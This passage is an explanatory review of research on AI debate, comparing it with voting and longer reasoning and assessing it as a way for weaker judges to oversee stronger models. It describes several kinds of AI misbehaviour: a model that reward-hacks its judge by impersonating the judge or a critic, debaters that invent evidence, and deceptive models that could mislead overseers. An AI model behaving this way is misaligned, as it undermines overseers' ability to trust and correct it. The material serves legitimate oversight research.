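Real messages did make the agents agree. After the debate, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Once all the agents share an error, a vote cannot remove it. Unanimity after a debate is therefore a poor sign that the answer is right.

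### Debate against one long chain of thought

Reasoning models can also spend extra compute by thinking longer before giving a single answer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one model a limit on thinking tokens and made the agents in a debate share the same limit. They tested Qwen3, two Gemini 2.5 models, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on questions that require linking several facts, the kind of problem Zhang and colleagues had suggested for testing debate.

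In the study's version of debate, two agents answer independently and criticize each other, and a further call chooses the final answer. In a separate method, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer. This is the study's nearest equivalent to self-consistency, though it involves no vote.

| Thinking-token limit | One chain (%) | Debate (%) | Independent answers and a judge (%) |
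|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Debate led only at 100 tokens, where, according to Tran and Kiela, the models produce no useful reasoning. It trailed by three points at 1,000 tokens and by less than one at 10,000. Debate beat the independent answers with a judge at every limit except the highest, where they tied. Splitting a small budget among agents leaves each with little room to think, and reading another agent's attempt may partly make up for that. The study doesn't show how a majority vote would have done.

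Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. On MuSiQue, the harder of the two benchmarks, debate beat a single chain by three to five points at every limit from 500 tokens up. But the single chains often stopped well short of the limit. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single model to analyze the question more thoroughly before answering, debate's average lead across those limits fell from 3.8 points to 1.6. So at least part of debate's advantage came from the single model leaving some of its thinking budget unused.

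Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect one chain to do at least as well. An agent writes its messages from the context it already has, so a message cannot contain more information about the answer than that context does. The argument assumes that the model makes perfect use of everything it reads. When the researchers replaced 70% of the words in a context with random ones, a team of agents working through the problem in steps overtook the single model. That test did not include debate.

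## Whether the result counts against debate as a method of oversight

The ICLR blogpost tests whether models give more correct answers when they debate, using questions that have an answer key. It does not discuss oversight, but AI safety researchers also study debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Whether the result also counts against this use of debate depends on how much the two uses have in common.

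### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training on many games is meant to teach agents to give answers that they can defend against an equally capable opponent. After training, an agent can answer questions without debating each one.

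The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, but one of their examples shows why it might be true. Suppose Alice has to count the primes below 16 and answers seven, when there are six. The judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime, so Alice has to break her count down. She claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob, her opponent, says the second count is false. Alice splits it into two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the count from 8 to 11. Two more splits leave Alice claiming that 9 is prime, which the judge can check. For primes below a trillion, about 40 splits replace a trillion checks.

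### What the inference needs

To get from the blogpost's result to the conclusion that oversight debate fails, we need four premises:

- Multi-agent debate does not beat a vote at equal compute.
- Oversight debate works by the same mechanism.
- Success means the same thing in both.
- A vote could replace the oversight debate.

The matched tests support the first premise fairly well for questions with short, fixed answers. The other three are weaker.

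In multi-agent debate, a gain can only come from agents changing their answers after reading one another's. If those changes are no more likely to lead towards the truth than away from it, as in the belief model of Choi and colleagues, the debate adds nothing. In oversight debate, only the judge has to learn something, so the debaters can hold their positions to the end.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) treats oversight and answer generation as separate purposes of debate. In the study, committees of two or three models debated 50 opinion questions, and their members ended with the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons. If debaters changed their answers as rarely on questions with a right answer, a vote after the debate would give much the same result as a vote before it, but a judge could still learn from their arguments.

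### The judge's accuracy

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate as an oversight method on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. In consultancy, the comparison method, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

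| Judge | Judge alone (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Human | 60 | 78 | 88 |

By the blogpost's standard, debate before a model judge failed. The judge answered 76% of the questions correctly after debate, while a model that read the story itself answered 92.5% correctly without any debate. For oversight, the relevant comparison is with the 48% the judge answered correctly on its own, because the judge stands in for a person who cannot check the evidence and so doesn't know whether to trust a model that can.

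More votes from the judge would probably not have helped either, because it had no access to the story and its 48% accuracy was about what guessing between two options would give.

Khan and colleagues also selected arguments for how well they persuaded a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is some evidence that an opponent makes lying harder, at least when the judge can rely on genuine quotes.

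### When everyone sees the same evidence

Much of that gain could come from the quotes, which gave the judge pieces of a text it had never seen. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested nine tasks, only some of which hid a source text from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random, but this is a weak baseline because the consultant then argues for the wrong answer half the time.

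How much debate improved on a judge answering alone depended on the task. Debate helped when an article was hidden from the judge, though giving the judge the article worked better still. It gave a small advantage or none on mathematics, logic and other tasks without hidden evidence. Kenton and colleagues knew that Huang and colleagues had found a vote does as well as debate, but they set this finding aside because they were studying how accurate a weak judge becomes. Their own results are a more direct reason to doubt debate as a method of oversight than the blogpost's results are.

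A theorem by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi seems to explain the pattern. Let Y be the right answer, X the input that every agent receives, and H the transcript of their debate. If no agent has evidence of its own, then

I(Y; H | X) = 0

where I(Y; H | X) measures how much the transcript reveals about the answer to someone who already has the input. As in Tran and Kiela's argument, messages that agents write from X cannot add to it, so a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from reading them.

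Real judges are not perfect reasoners. The product of two large primes determines its factors, so a message stating the factors adds no information in this sense. It still greatly helps a judge who can multiply but cannot factor. Alice and Bob's argument about primes helps the judge in the same way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that models with limited computation can gain from debate, but also from more samples or longer reasoning. The theorem therefore does not determine which of these is the best use of compute.

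He also built Hidden Profile, a task in which agents have to share evidence to succeed. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four candidates. All five see the same four criteria, which favor a wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six further criteria, which favor the right candidate.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |
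| Debate with split evidence | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Vote over 5 samples with split evidence | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 samples with split evidence | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Placebo debate, with messages about other questions | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Random guess | 25.0 | – |

Debate beat the vote at nearly the same number of tokens, but it did worse than guessing. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases. The agents mostly failed to share useful information, so splitting evidence among them gives debate a chance to help but doesn't guarantee that it will. However, the model was small, and the debate had no judge or opponent. A debater who wins by producing favorable evidence has a stronger reason to disclose it.

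### Why a vote is not a substitute

Hidden Profile also shows that voting over more samples can make a shared error more likely to win. Accuracy fell from 7.7% with 5 samples to 1.0% with 30, because the common evidence pointed most samples to the same wrong candidate.

An overseer cannot rule out that the models all give the same false answer. If they have learned the same mistake or all aim to mislead, a vote among them returns the false answer by a large majority, and adding copies only makes the majority look more convincing. Debate used for oversight rewards one copy for exposing the other's errors or deception. That doesn't help with an error neither copy can detect, and it fails if the judge finds the false argument more convincing.

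The overseer can also hold a vote among judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with people who read debates about unfamiliar science and technology. Single judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, and with weighted voting among several judges it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The vote supplemented the debate rather than replacing it. With model judges, no way of combining verdicts significantly improved the group's accuracy.

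### Did anyone match the judge's compute?

An equal-compute test of oversight would give a judge working alone as many tokens as it spends on reading and assessing a debate, to use for thinking longer or voting over more samples. In 2024, Khan and colleagues limited both debates and consultancies to 900 words, so transcript length cannot explain debate's lead over consultancy. But their judge working alone was given only the question and the two answers. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 add useful evidence, but none includes the full comparison.

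*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19, using judges with different prior beliefs. With debate, human judges reached 70.1% accuracy and model judges with assigned personas reached 78.5%. Because the experiment compared debate only with consultancy, it does not show how accurate the judges would have been on their own with the same effort.

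Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters and gave neither any hidden text. The human judges were not experts. Debate raised their accuracy by 16 points to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The gain is more impressive when compared with consultancy, which left human accuracy almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

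Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their experiments, a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge was scored on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings of debater and judge and made no clear difference in two. One of the three gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt.

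Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after seeing a critique. In one of those pairings, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had worked out for itself fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. With only five pairings, this pattern is plausible but not established. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

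Elasky and colleagues also ran a partial compute control on the programming problems. They added a second consultant so that consultancy used about as much compute on arguments as debate did, but they did not match the judge's compute. The second consultant produced no significant gain in one pairing and lowered the score in the other.

In a further test, the researchers moved compute to the judge by replacing a 35-billion-parameter model with a 122-billion-parameter one. The consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5 while the debate score stayed at about 83, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate may therefore be much less necessary when a better judge is available, but Irving and colleagues designed it for cases in which no better judge is available.

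All of these experiments used debate to assess finished answers, whereas the original proposal was to use it to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker, unchanging judge as the reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which won when the judge rejected the solution.

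Without the critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key.

The budgets were unequal, since debate needed more training steps than the method without a critic. However, extra steps would not have helped that method, because it kept getting worse with more training after its peak. The result also depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without the limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

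### When competition makes the judge worse

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that competitive debate can seriously worsen results on a task that resembles oversight, deciding whether a response by GPT-4 contains an error. They compared competitive debate before a judge with consensus-seeking debate, modeled on Society of Minds, and with a collaborative protocol of their own. The table gives averages over ten runs of F2, a score that gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms. The model listed first also acts as the judge.

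| Models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate scored 10 to 38 points below the better model working alone. In the transcripts, debaters invented evidence, misread the task requirements and made overconfident claims.

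Chen and colleagues use game theory to explain the danger. Suppose that both debaters argue equally well for their assigned sides whether or not they are right. The judge then cannot learn anything about the truth from their messages, so it does best to ignore them. If the judge ignores the messages, neither debater can gain by arguing differently. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better by changing only their own strategy, and it leaves the judge exactly as accurate as it would be without the debate.

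This is a worst case, because the same game can have other equilibria in which the arguments are informative. Chen and colleagues accept that earlier oversight experiments may have reached them. The argument also assumes that false statements carry no penalty, which is doubtful when a program marks genuine quotes or the judge can check a claim such as "9 is prime". It also cannot explain scores far below those of a single model. An ideal judge would never do worse by reading a debate, so those losses must come from judges who believe bad arguments.

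The proof that collaboration is at least as good as competition compares the best equilibrium of collaborative debate with the worst equilibrium of competitive debate, so it is less informative than it sounds. The experiments are better evidence. In the collaborative protocol, debaters are instructed to supply evidence that the other missed, concede correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. They skip the debate if they agree at the start. Competitive debate improved when it skipped those cases too, but it still scored lower than collaborative debate for every pair of models.

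The collaborative protocol also beat self-consistency at equal compute, scoring higher at about 14,700 tokens than a vote over 14 samples from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. A vote over samples from both models leveled off at an F2 of about 82, even with 28 calls. Based on the ten-run averages for that pair, the protocol may lead the mixed vote by only one or two points. On GSM8K, with two smaller models and 16 calls, the protocol scored 90.6%, no better than the 90.8% from a vote with the better model.

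This result is an exception to the usual finding that voting does as well as debate, and it comes from a task close to oversight. But the judge was one of the two models in the debate, so the experiment does not test whether a weaker judge can supervise stronger models. The protocol also relies on the debaters following an instruction to be truthful. A deceptive model can ignore that instruction, and a cooperative partner is probably less likely than an opponent to expose the deception.
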